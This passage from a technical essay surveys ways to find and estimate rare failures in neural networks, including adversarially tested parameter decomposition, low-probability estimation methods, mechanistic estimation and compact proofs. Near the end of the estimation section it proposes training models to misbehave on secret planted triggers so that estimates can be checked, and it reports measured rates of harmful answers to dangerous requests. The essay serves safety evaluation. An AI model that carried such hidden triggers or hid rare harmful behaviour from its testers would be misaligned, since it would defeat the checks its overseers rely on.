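| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, changing only pieces that the predictor marks as unimportant makes the model far worse than guessing uniformly.

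### Six pieces or 150

The adversarial search also changes the circuit found. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" next with 58.6% probability. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces responsible for this prediction, once with the adversarial search and once without it. They then measured the probability of "her" with the other pieces turned off, set to random strengths, or set to the strengths the search chose.

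| Pieces found | Others off | Others random | Others chosen by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, without the search | 89.5% | 96.9% | Under 0.05% |
| 150, with the search | 100% | 99.9% | 44.3% |

The six pieces are an excellent explanation by ordinary standards. They form two clear pathways, one carrying the femaleness of "princess" and one responding to "lost", and they also work for "The lady lost". But their prediction is much more confident than the full model's, because they omit the pathways that favour other words.

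An example with brackets shows that the omitted pieces can matter even without an adversary. After "< u , v", the full model predicts ">" with 54.7% probability. If a researcher keeps only the circuit's pieces and then removes the attention output pieces in layer 1, the probability stays at almost 100%, so those pieces look unnecessary. But removing that layer's attention output pieces from the full model at that position cuts the probability to 1.5%.

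Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research on circuits, because most of it uses no adversarial search.

### Is complete robustness worth wanting?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition should not have to survive every adversarial search, so a divergence of 40 may be less damaging than it looks. The thousands of pieces that an input doesn't need still produce a little interference, which normally cancels out. An adversary can remove only the pieces whose interference pushes one way, so that the remaining interference adds up. In a footnote to the version published by Goodfire, where several of them work, they accept that such pieces are slightly involved in the computation, but only in "exponentially rare edge cases". Leaving them out makes the explanation much shorter and loses little.

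The arithmetic supports them. Suppose 9,800 unneeded pieces each shift a word's score by 0.001, half of them up and half down. Removing each piece with probability one half typically shifts the score by about 0.05. An adversary who removes every piece that pushes the score down shifts it by 4.9, about 100 times as much. The chance that a random removal has even half that effect is less than 1 in 10^500. To withstand this adversary, an explanation would need to list thousands of pieces for every input.

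However, this shows only that harmful combinations are rare among random ones, and people do not remove pieces at random. A tester might remove everything related to one topic. Bushnaq and colleagues accept this and suggest requiring robustness to the combinations that someone might realistically use. They also want to merge explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model, which works only if the pieces needed for one text do not spoil the output on another. They say it is unclear how much robustness this takes and whether their decomposition has enough.

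The published test also fits the argument poorly. The footnote describes particular sets of pieces failing on particular inputs. But as Bushnaq and colleagues mention in another footnote, the search had to choose multipliers shared across a batch of 128 texts, and the divergence of 40 is an average over that batch. Interference specific to one text should largely cancel out over so many, although activations overlap a lot across texts, so interference could still explain part of the damage. In the bracket example, the strict test also pointed to pieces that the full model demonstrably needs.

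So complete robustness is the wrong target, but this argument probably doesn't justify most of the divergence of 40. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves suspect that much more robustness is achievable.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by taking the combination found after 320 steps and restoring its pieces a few at a time. If the damage is accumulated interference, restoring any small group of pieces should repair little of it. If restoring a few dozen pieces repairs most of the damage, the predictor fails to capture a real mechanism.

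The same question arises for feature-based methods. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread suggests that the ability to analyse a whole model may depend on whether interference can be ignored. A follow-up mentions that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the connected features were never active together. Ignoring those connections is safe on average, but, as with dead features, some may still be needed on very rare inputs.

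### Evidence that components can be tested one at a time

Without the formal guarantees that some researchers seek for circuits, the case for testing components separately depends on experiments. One check is to remove two components together and compare the result with what their separate removals predict. In the bracket example, removing one component cut the probability of ">" from 54.7% to 15.8%, and removing another cut it to 24.3%. If the two act independently, their effects on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), should add up, which predicts a probability of 4.8% with both removed. Bushnaq and colleagues measured 4.6%.

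That result is encouraging, but it covers one pair on one input, and the model's roughly 10,000 pieces form about 50 million pairs. Even if researchers tested 3,000 random pairs and found that all of them behaved independently, up to 0.1% of all pairs, or about 50,000, could still interact. Researchers would therefore do better to start with the pairs most likely to interact, such as those that are active together or write in similar directions.

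Changing one piece should also leave unrelated behaviour alone. Bushnaq and colleagues edited a single piece so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but standard fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked an easy case. In a hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, training worked better once the author restricted it to the one piece whose description mentioned only German. Both results suggest some pieces are fairly separate, but neither is evidence about a typical piece.

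The most important missing evidence is a test of whether the decomposition is right about rare mechanisms. The adversarial search looks for the worst combination of pieces, but it averages the resulting divergence over inputs. The batch in the published test had 65,536 positions, so a mechanism that acts on one position in a million had only about a 6% chance of appearing. Such a mechanism is also at the limit of what counts as live, because Bushnaq and colleagues required an average importance above one in a million. To test rare mechanisms, they would have to collect inputs for each piece, measure the divergence on those inputs alone, and report the worst pieces as well as the average.

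Rare mechanisms may at least be easier to separate than common ones. In an online discussion of the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say that the method would struggle to tell apart circuits that are active at every position, but that the problem is much more manageable when circuits are not always active.

The most convincing test would use faults whose location is known. One team could damage 100 rarely used mechanisms in a model, making some of the faults appear only when two mechanisms are active together. A second team, without knowing what had changed, would decompose the damaged model into components and test them one at a time, while a third would spend the same effort testing the whole model from the outside. If the second team found most of the single faults, and many more than the third, that would show that testing components is useful. The share of paired faults it missed would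 show how limited this method is when faults depend on two mechanisms.

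## Can failures too rare to sample be estimated?

A developer who doesn't trust any list of a model's components can still try to estimate how often the whole model does one particular bad thing. Low-probability estimation aims to give a useful estimate from thousands or millions of runs when the rule of three would require billions. It needs a precise description of the inputs and a yes-or-no test for the bad output.

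Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. A single arbitrary token served as the "bad" output, and the model always produced its highest-scoring token. The inputs came from eight sources of independently drawn tokens, such as random hexadecimal characters or jumbled English words. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each source. They then chose tokens that the model produced on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion, and limited each method to 65,536 runs. In that many runs, random sampling has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of finding a one-in-a-billion output.

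### Searching for inputs that cause the failure

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution in which the failure is more common, then corrects for the change. If an input has probability p under the original distribution and q under the new one, a failure on that input counts as p/q instead of 1. The average over all samples, counting successes as 0, is an unbiased estimate of the original failure rate.

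Suppose a model fails whenever its input contains a certain phrase, which normally happens once in a billion inputs. A tester samples inputs so that the phrase appears in one in 100. About 10 of 1,000 samples then fail. Because the phrase is 10⁷ times as common as normal, each failure counts as 10⁻⁷ of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 10 × 10⁻⁷ / 1,000, or one in a billion.

The hard part is finding a good new distribution without knowing the phrase. Wu and Hilton tried two methods. The first treats each position in the input separately. It estimates how much each possible token there would raise the target token's score, makes the helpful tokens more likely, and repeats with new samples. This misses combinations, such as a target that appears only when the last two input tokens match. The second method takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time and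 favouring changes that raise the target's score. It did better on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in them.

If the search never finds an input that causes the failure, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton give an extreme example, a model that computes SHA-256, which is a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen result is infeasible, yet the probability of that result is easy to estimate because the function's outputs behave as if random. Rare mechanisms could cause a milder form of this problem. A small change to the input usually has no effect through an idle ReLU neuron, so a search guided by small improvements may not detect that the neuron matters.

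Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs. They estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a fixed query. To make harmful answers more common, they build an unsafe version of the model by shifting its activations in a direction that separates unsafe examples from safe ones. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

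The researchers tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most likely words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. The new method matched the rates from repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Even an innocent rewording of a request could change its risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

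The comparison supports the method only for probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, because 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to confirm anything much rarer. The result also depends on the program that judged the answers. A judge that mistook one harmless answer in 10,000 for a harmful one would wrongly flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. The estimate will also usually be too low if the unsafe version rarely gives some kind of harmful answer that the original sometimes gives.

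### Recombining activations

Wu and Hilton also proposed a method that doesn't have to find a failing input. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) works on the activations from which the model computes its final token scores, or logits:

1. Run the model on n random inputs, record these activations, and rescale them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally.
2. Find the shortest rescaled activation that would make the model produce the target token, and note its direction.
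3. Split each recorded activation into a part along that direction and a remainder.
4. Combine every part with every remainder, which gives n² artificial activations.
5. Calculate the share of these that would produce the target token.

With 65,536 inputs, this gives 4.3 billion combinations. Suppose the model produces the target only when the part and the remainder both have unusual values, each of which occurs on one input in 10,000. The sample will contain about 6.5 cases of each, so about 43 of the combinations will produce the target. The estimated probability is one in 100 million, even though probably none of the real inputs produced the target.

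This estimate is correct only if the part and the remainder are independent, but the rescaling ensures only that they are uncorrelated. If the two unusual values never occur together, the true probability is zero. If they always occur together, it is one in 10,000, which is 10,000 times the estimate.

In the original tests, both versions of importance sampling beat QLD, and QLD beat a simple constant guess. But many of the estimates were exactly zero, which made Wu and Hilton's error measure infinite. To avoid this, they fitted a correction to each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which someone testing a real model would not have.

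### A rare event as a product of common ones

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without this correction and added a method based on multilevel splitting. Splitting requires a score that rises as the model gets closer to failing. Suppose half of all inputs reach level 1, half of those reach level 2, and so on, and the model fails at level 30. The probability of failure is then ½³⁰, or about one in 1.07 billion. A few thousand samples are enough to estimate each factor of ½, if the tester can generate new samples that have already reached the previous level.

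Parulekar and Liu apply this to final-layer activations. Their score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the model produces the target when the score is above zero.

1. Start with 2,000 activations from random inputs.
2. Set a level that 40% of them reach. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of the survivors.
3. Move each activation in 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level. A probability distribution fitted to real activations keeps the moves realistic.
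4. Repeat until the level reaches zero, then multiply the surviving shares together.

The method needs about 23 rounds to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-billion event. It uses activations because text cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts, so some of the final activations may not correspond to any possible text. It also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target token.

### Scoring an estimate of something rare

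The best method depends on how the estimates are scored. Squared error is useless here, because an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion event has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. This loss depends only on r, but it is infinite when the estimate is zero.

Parulekar and Liu generalise it. For a true probability q and an estimate p, their loss is

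∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from q to p

The tiny constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero, and α controls how heavily the loss punishes underestimates. They then weight the result so that the same relative error costs about the same however rare the event is. With α at 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor cost the same. With α at 2, the loss is the Itakura–Saito loss apart from ε. Ignoring ε, some typical losses are:

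| Estimate | Loss with α = 1.5 | Loss with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

The ranking changes with α. The table below gives each method's average loss over the eight kinds of input.

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | α = 1.5, 2 layers | α = 1.5, 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | α = 2, 2 layers | α = 2, 4 layers |
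|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

Splitting does best when both kinds of error cost the same, although it roughly ties with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD does best when underestimates cost more, because it tends to guess too high. Importance sampling, which won the original comparison, now comes last because so many of its estimates are zero. (Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the original QLD program, which improved its results.)

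QLD's caution is unreliable, which matters to a developer who might choose it out of worry about catastrophic failures. With α at 2, even an estimate a billion times too high would have a loss of only about 20, so QLD's average losses of 857 and 2,017 must come from some severe underestimates.

The true probabilities are also uncertain. A one-in-a-billion token appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs, so its measured frequency has a typical error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the rarest tokens for this reason, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD with α at 1.5.

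They also tested how much splitting depends on the distribution fitted to the activations. They estimated the probabilities of 12 tokens on hexadecimal inputs, using distributions with heavier or thinner tails (heavier tails make extreme values more likely). None of the 12 estimates was too low by a factor of 1,000 or more with the heaviest tails, but one was with the default setting, six were with thinner tails, and 11 were with a Gaussian distribution. The choice of distribution hardly mattered on two other kinds of input. A tester who did not know the true probabilities would have had trouble telling which distribution to trust.

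All these tests used random strings, single-token outputs and models with at most four layers. As Wu and Hilton point out, a developer worried about one token could filter it out. The failures that matter usually span many tokens.

### Working out the answer from the network's structure

Someone who understands a network well enough might be able to estimate how often it fails without observing a failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates this with a detector that calls an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If the conditions are independent and each holds on one input in a million, all three hold on one input in 10¹⁸, so random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate how often each one holds with about a million runs, or three million in total,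 and multiply the results.

Three million runs would give only a crude estimate. Each condition occurs about once in its million runs on average, so there is a 75% chance that at least one of the three never occurs, which would make the estimate zero. With 100 million runs per condition, the estimate would typically be within about 17% of the truth, and the total would still be less than a billionth of 10¹⁸ runs.

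The saving comes from multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities, which is valid only if the conditions are independent. Suppose one rare mechanism makes all three conditions hold together on one input in a billion. Each condition still holds on about one input in a million, but the true probability of a catastrophe is now a billion times the estimate. A tester could easily miss the mechanism, because it accounts for only one in 1,000 of the cases in which any given condition holds. Knight and Leveson's programs similarly failed together more often than independence would predict.

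The Alignment Research Center wants the case for independence to come from an explanation of the network rather than from a failure to see overlaps in a sample. It calls such estimates mechanistic, though it has no formal definition of the term. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a rough argument from its structure suggests that its average output is 0. If a tester tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ, because the structural argument gives no reason to expect the other inputs to behave like those 100.

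The group's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every kind of network has a mechanistic method that is at least as accurate as sampling in the same computing time. The method may use an explanation of the particular network, and this explanation could be about as long as the network's list of parameters and need not be understandable to humans. The researchers hope that a method that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling when the network is trained, because trained networks have more structure to exploit.

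Estimating a network's average output without running it on any inputs has now proved more efficient than sampling in one special case. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random parameters. MLPs are simple networks in which each layer feeds into the next. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the approximate means and correlations of the activations in each layer. For greater accuracy, it adds higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure how far the activations are from a Gaussian distribution. The method needs few cumulants in a wide random network because each neuron adds up many small, nearly unrelated contributions, and such sums are close to Gaussian.

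For networks of a fixed depth, the programs provably reach a small typical error ε in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the number of neurons per layer, while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof assumes smooth polynomial functions in place of ReLUs, but the experiments used ReLUs. In networks with 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the best versions sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The programs are also often slower than sampling in practice because nobody has optimised them.

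The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. For probabilities around one in 570,000, their typical error was under 30%. Their method still did better than the others they tried at probabilities not far above one in 57 million.

### From random networks to trained ones

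The method relies on the parameters being random. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can become important, and the method leaves most of them out. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The "inductive step" would update an explanation of the network after every training step to identify which cumulants to track. The researchers expect this to be much harder.

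Real inputs are another obstacle, because no formula describes the messages that people send to a chatbot. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme, suggests learning the distribution of inputs from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically. The researcher argues that training may have shaped the model to look safe, but nothing has shaped the input data in that way. Messages from attackers are an exception. The researcher admits that the group doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of using a network's structure to improve an estimate, and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

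If the programme succeeded, developers could also train a model to reduce the estimate. Ordinary training can't teach a model to avoid a catastrophe too rare to occur during training, but a mechanistic estimate could account for it. So far, Wu and colleagues have used their method only to train a tiny network to imitate another tiny network with random parameters, and it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

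### Extrapolating from more common behaviour

Jones and colleagues treat the model as a black box and extrapolate from its riskiest known queries. They give each query a score of −ln(−ln p), where p is the probability that the query produces a bad output. Under extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, the highest score should rise by a roughly constant amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

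Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million probability of causing a failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The natural logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −13.8 to −9.2. If its magnitude keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 100,000 will have a probability of about 1.7%.

To test this, Jones and colleagues had a language model write queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries per substance. They measured the probability that each of four Claude models would reply to each query with a particular harmful text. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

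The extrapolation's forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, was wrong by a factor of about 250. The extrapolation was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. The extrapolation was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If this figure and the average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

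The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and the new queries always came from the same source as the old ones. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase, which would mean extending the line twice as far on a logarithmic scale as anyone has checked.

The method works best when risk rises gradually from ordinary queries to the worst ones. A fault that depends on one strange token may not follow this pattern. If none of the 1,000 test queries contains the token, their scores may be exactly the same as in a model without the fault.

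### Exaggerating what training changed

Developers often have versions of a model from before and after a round of training and want to know whether the training introduced a rare fault. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) proposes exaggerating the difference between the versions so that such faults occur more often.

A simple way to exaggerate the difference is to change the score of every possible next token:

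new score = score after + a × (score after − score before)

The constant a controls the strength. Suppose training has raised the probability of a harmful token from one in a million to one in 10,000, a hundredfold increase in its odds, and has hardly changed the other tokens' relative scores. Setting a to 1 raises the odds another hundredfold, to about one in 100, so a tester needs hundreds of samples instead of tens of thousands to see the behaviour several times.

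Exaggerating the difference that training made finds failures but does not estimate how often they occur, because people will not use the exaggerated model. To get an estimate, a tester could use the exaggerated model in place of Angell and colleagues' unsafe version and reweight its answers. The method doesn't help find faults that were equally common before and after training, because there is no difference to exaggerate. Exaggeration can also produce strange text that neither version would write, so the tester has to check each failure against the real model.

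### What the tail may violate

Each of these methods replaces missing observations with an assumption about the tail. Importance sampling assumes that the search finds all the important kinds of failure. QLD assumes independence, and splitting assumes that a fitted distribution remains accurate for activations more extreme than any in the sample. Extrapolation assumes that the trend continues. The method for random networks has a proof, but the proof assumes random parameters.

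More ordinary samples won't necessarily expose a wrong assumption. The hexadecimal test suggests that two distributions can agree on the first 100,000 inputs and still differ a thousandfold at probabilities near one in a billion. Combining methods helps only if their assumptions fail in different places. If importance sampling gives zero and QLD gives one in a million, the developer knows that at least one estimate is wrong. If both give low estimates, they may have missed the same isolated mechanism.

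These estimates are therefore most useful for comparing versions of a model or deciding where to search harder. They are weak evidence that a failure is rare enough to ignore, because a severe underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model, while an overestimate may waste the developer's time.

### A test with known rare failures

To find out whether the methods scale, researchers need larger models with known failure rates, which they could create by planting the failures. One team would train language models of several sizes to misbehave in response to 200 secret triggers, such as particular combinations of a name, a place and a date. The team would also write the program that generates the test inputs, so it would know exactly how often each trigger appears, from once in 100,000 inputs to once in a trillion.

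They would not need a trillion runs to find the true failure rate. Running the model on a few thousand inputs that contain a trigger would give its conditional error, and multiplying this by the trigger's frequency would give the rate. (They would also have to check inputs that nearly match the trigger, in case the behaviour has spread to those.)

Half of the planted failures should become gradually more likely as an input gets closer to the trigger, and the other half should appear only when the trigger is complete. A second team, which knows the bad outputs but not the triggers, would estimate each failure's rate using at most a million runs. Both teams would agree beforehand on how heavily to penalize underestimates.

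The methods scale if their estimates stay within, say, a factor of ten of the true rates as the models grow and the failures become rarer. Methods that succeed only on the gradual failures cannot rule out the isolated ones. Planted failures may differ from natural ones, so the test should also include natural failures with rates of around one in ten million. A billion runs of a small model would produce about 100 cases of each, enough to measure its true rate to within about 10%.

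## What would a guarantee for every component require?

Every estimate of a failure too rare to sample depends on an assumption about a tail that nobody has observed. A guarantee for every component would require evidence about each component instead. Testers could run each component many times, or mathematicians could prove from the network's parameters that it works. Testing is simpler, and for a single component it takes less work than one might expect.

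### Testing 10,000 components

Suppose a tester wants to show that each of m components fails on at most a fraction ε of the inputs that activate it. The tester checks each component on n independent inputs that activate it and sees no failures. A component whose true failure rate is above ε would pass with a probability of less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The probability that at least one such component passes is therefore less than m × e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ, the risk that the tester will accept, gives

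n = ln(m/δ) / ε

With ε at 0.001 and δ at 0.05, a single component needs about 3,000 tests, as the rule of three predicts. If there are 10,000 components, each needs about 12,200 tests. That is only about four times as many, because the number of tests per component grows with the logarithm of the number of components. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for an image classifier, where a guarantee covering 3,840 components at once takes only about twice as many samples as a guarantee for one.

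Combinations of components are another matter:

| What the tester checks | Number of cases | Activations needed for each | Tests in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Every component | 10,000 | 12,200 | 122 million |
| Every pair | 50 million | 20,700 | 1 trillion |
| Every group of three | 167 billion | 28,800 | 4.8 quadrillion |

These totals assume that each test covers one case. An input that activates 205 components, as in Bushnaq and colleagues' model, covers about 21,000 pairs. Testers would need far fewer inputs if they could choose which components each input activates, but nobody can yet write inputs that way.

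The totals also assume that the tester can write inputs that activate a given component. If a component is active on one natural input in a million, a tester who relies on natural inputs needs about 12.2 billion of them. One sample of that size would serve all the components together, so their number adds little difficulty, and a service with a billion uses a day would collect it in less than two weeks. But two such components, if they activate independently, are both active on only one input in a trillion. Collecting 20,700 joint activations would take the same service about 57,000 years, which is as impractical as testing flight software for one failure in a billion hours.

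### What a clean record leaves open

Demanding no failures would reject many good components. A component that fails once in 10,000 activations is ten times better than the target, but it has only a 30% chance of getting through 12,200 tests without a failure. If the tester instead ran 30,000 tests on each component, they could accept up to eight failures at the same overall risk, and 99.6% of components with this failure rate would pass.

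The guarantee also depends on what counts as a failure. If a component fails when the whole model's output is wrong while that component is active, then limiting every component's failure rate to 0.1% also limits the model's average error rate to 0.1%. If a component fails when it does its own job wrongly, the errors can add up. With 205 components active at each position and each wrong 0.1% of the time, up to about 20% of positions could contain an error.

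Finally, tests on constructed inputs guarantee only how a component behaves on inputs of that kind. For example, the texts that De Schamphelaere and colleagues' tool wrote were a poor guide to the real passages in which features were active.

### Typical and worst-case interference

Testing components separately is a poor way to measure interference, which depends on what else is active. Suppose k features are active at strength 1, and the directions of any two features overlap by μ or −μ. A reading along one feature's direction then picks up about k unwanted contributions of size μ. These partly cancel if their signs are random, giving a typical error of μ√k, but the error grows to μk if they all have the same sign.

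For 100 active features and an overlap of 0.05, the typical error is 0.5 and the worst is 5, which is large enough to hide the feature's own contribution of 1. With random signs, the chance that all 100 contributions are positive is less than one in 10³⁰, so random tests would not find the worst case. But features that occur together in real text are not a random selection, and an attacker can choose them.

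A guarantee has to assume the worst signs. An active feature then reads at least 1 − μ(k − 1), and an inactive one reads at most μk. A single cut-off separates the two on every input if

k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

With an overlap of 0.05, the guarantee holds for at most 10 active features. With an overlap of 0.01, it holds for at most 50. If the signs are random, about 260 features can be active at an overlap of 0.01 before 0.1% of readings are wrong.

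Handling the worst case also requires more dimensions. When there are far more features than dimensions, some pair must overlap by about 1/√d or more, where d is the number of dimensions. By this argument, reading 100 active features correctly on every input takes about 40,000 dimensions. Getting 99.9% of readings right takes about 4,000. Training on average loss does little to favor using the other 36,000.

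### How much a network can compute in superposition

Computing with features takes far more room than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of tasks, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Storing m features can take as few as log m neurons, but computing them takes at least about √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters. In the version for the 2026 ICLR conference, Adler and Shavit also give a construction for tasks such as pairwise AND that comes close to this minimum. (The AND of two features is 1 only when both are present.)

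These results limit how long a full list of components could be. If we ignore constant factors, a network with 67 million parameters, like the one Bushnaq and colleagues split up, could compute at most a few million features. They found about 10,000 live pieces. The limit is too loose to show whether their list is complete, but it does mean that a complete list would be finite.

Reliable computation is possible in superposition. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a network that computes the AND of every pair of m features to within a small error, using roughly m^(2/3) neurons. For 1,000 features, that is about 100 neurons for 500,000 pairs, again ignoring constants and logarithms. This is below Adler and Shavit's minimum because computing every pair is one regular task, while their minimum applies when the network might have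 to compute any of a great many different sets of functions. Hänni and colleagues also designed error-correcting layers that let a deep network keep computing in superposition without interference building up.

In both cases, the researchers chose the parameters so that they could prove the network worked. A trained network comes with no such proof and may lack the corrections that these proofs rely on.

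### Most sparse signals or all of them

Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a long, sparse list of numbers, meaning one that is mostly zeros, from fewer measurements than the list has entries. Recovering active features from a layer's activations is a similar problem. Mathematicians distinguish sharply between a method that works on most sparse lists and one that works on all of them.

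A standard method for recovering a list of 1,000 numbers from 500 random measurements picks the list that fits the measurements and has the smallest sum of absolute values. Calculations that the statistician David Donoho published in 2006 imply that this method recovers nearly all lists with up to about 190 nonzero numbers. Recovery is guaranteed for every list only up to about 45 nonzero numbers. Near 190, some lists fail, but random testing would almost never find one.

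Checking the stronger guarantee for a particular set of measurements is also hard. A direct check for 45 nonzero numbers would have to consider about 10⁷⁸ possible sets of positions. Andreas Tillmann and Marc Pfetsch proved that calculating the standard quantities behind such guarantees is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always works, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Mathematicians can prove that random measurements almost certainly have the required property, but they can't efficiently confirm it for a particular set. Those proofs don't directly apply to a trained network, because it is a particular case and isn't random.

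Checking the overlap of each pair of directions is easy, but it gives a much weaker guarantee, such as the one above that is limited to 10 active features. A guarantee that covers more inputs is harder to check. Someone who settles for "most inputs" needs neither guarantee, but then has no protection against the exceptions.

### Proofs about 151 small transformers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to turn an understanding of a network into a proof. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

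The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one smaller, then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to prove a minimum accuracy for each model. The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible sequences, which gives the exact accuracy. A shorter one checks only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). This is enough because the head averages the contributions of the numbers it attends to. If the model outputs the largest number when the remaining places all hold one smaller number, and also when they all hold another, it does so when they hold a mixture of the two.

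Even shorter proofs take the worst case of each part of the model separately and add them up:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Mean proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Add up separate worst cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

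Adding the parts' separate worst cases lowers the accuracy that can be proved, because those cases may never occur together. Suppose one part of a model adds 5 to the right answer's lead when the last number is 1, but only 1 when it is 2. Another part subtracts 3 in the first case and adds 1 in the second. The right answer leads by 2 either way. But the worst cases are 1 and −3, which add up to −2, so the proof has to count these sequences as errors. The refinement in the table reduces this problem by moving the two parts' shared effect into one of them before taking the worst cases.

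Gross and colleagues compare such a proof to an ablation in which the unexplained parts of the model take whatever values do the most harm. A proof is therefore a much stricter test of an explanation than the usual average over ablations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) judged four interpretability methods by criteria from the philosophy of science. They considered compact proofs promising because these proofs take many of the criteria into account.

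### A proved average can hide a broken mechanism

All these proofs concern average accuracy over uniformly random sequences, so they can hide rare failures, as a test score can. In a typical model, the circuit that copies numbers is unreliable for about the seven smallest of the 64 numbers. One of those seven is the right answer only when all four numbers in the sequence are among them, which happens in 2,401 sequences, or about 0.01% of the total. The right answer is 0 for only one sequence in 16.8 million.

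An average error of 0.08% amounts to about 13,000 wrong sequences. A model could fail on all 2,401 small-number sequences and still have that average accuracy. The 95.3% bound leaves nearly 800,000 sequences without a guarantee, over 300 times the number of small-number sequences.

The method could produce stricter guarantees because, as Gross and colleagues point out, it extends to other input distributions. A researcher could prove a separate bound for each of the 64 correct answers and report the lowest. That would be a guarantee for every mechanism in the sense that matters here, although running a model this small on every sequence would be easier.

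### Small errors that a proof cannot cancel

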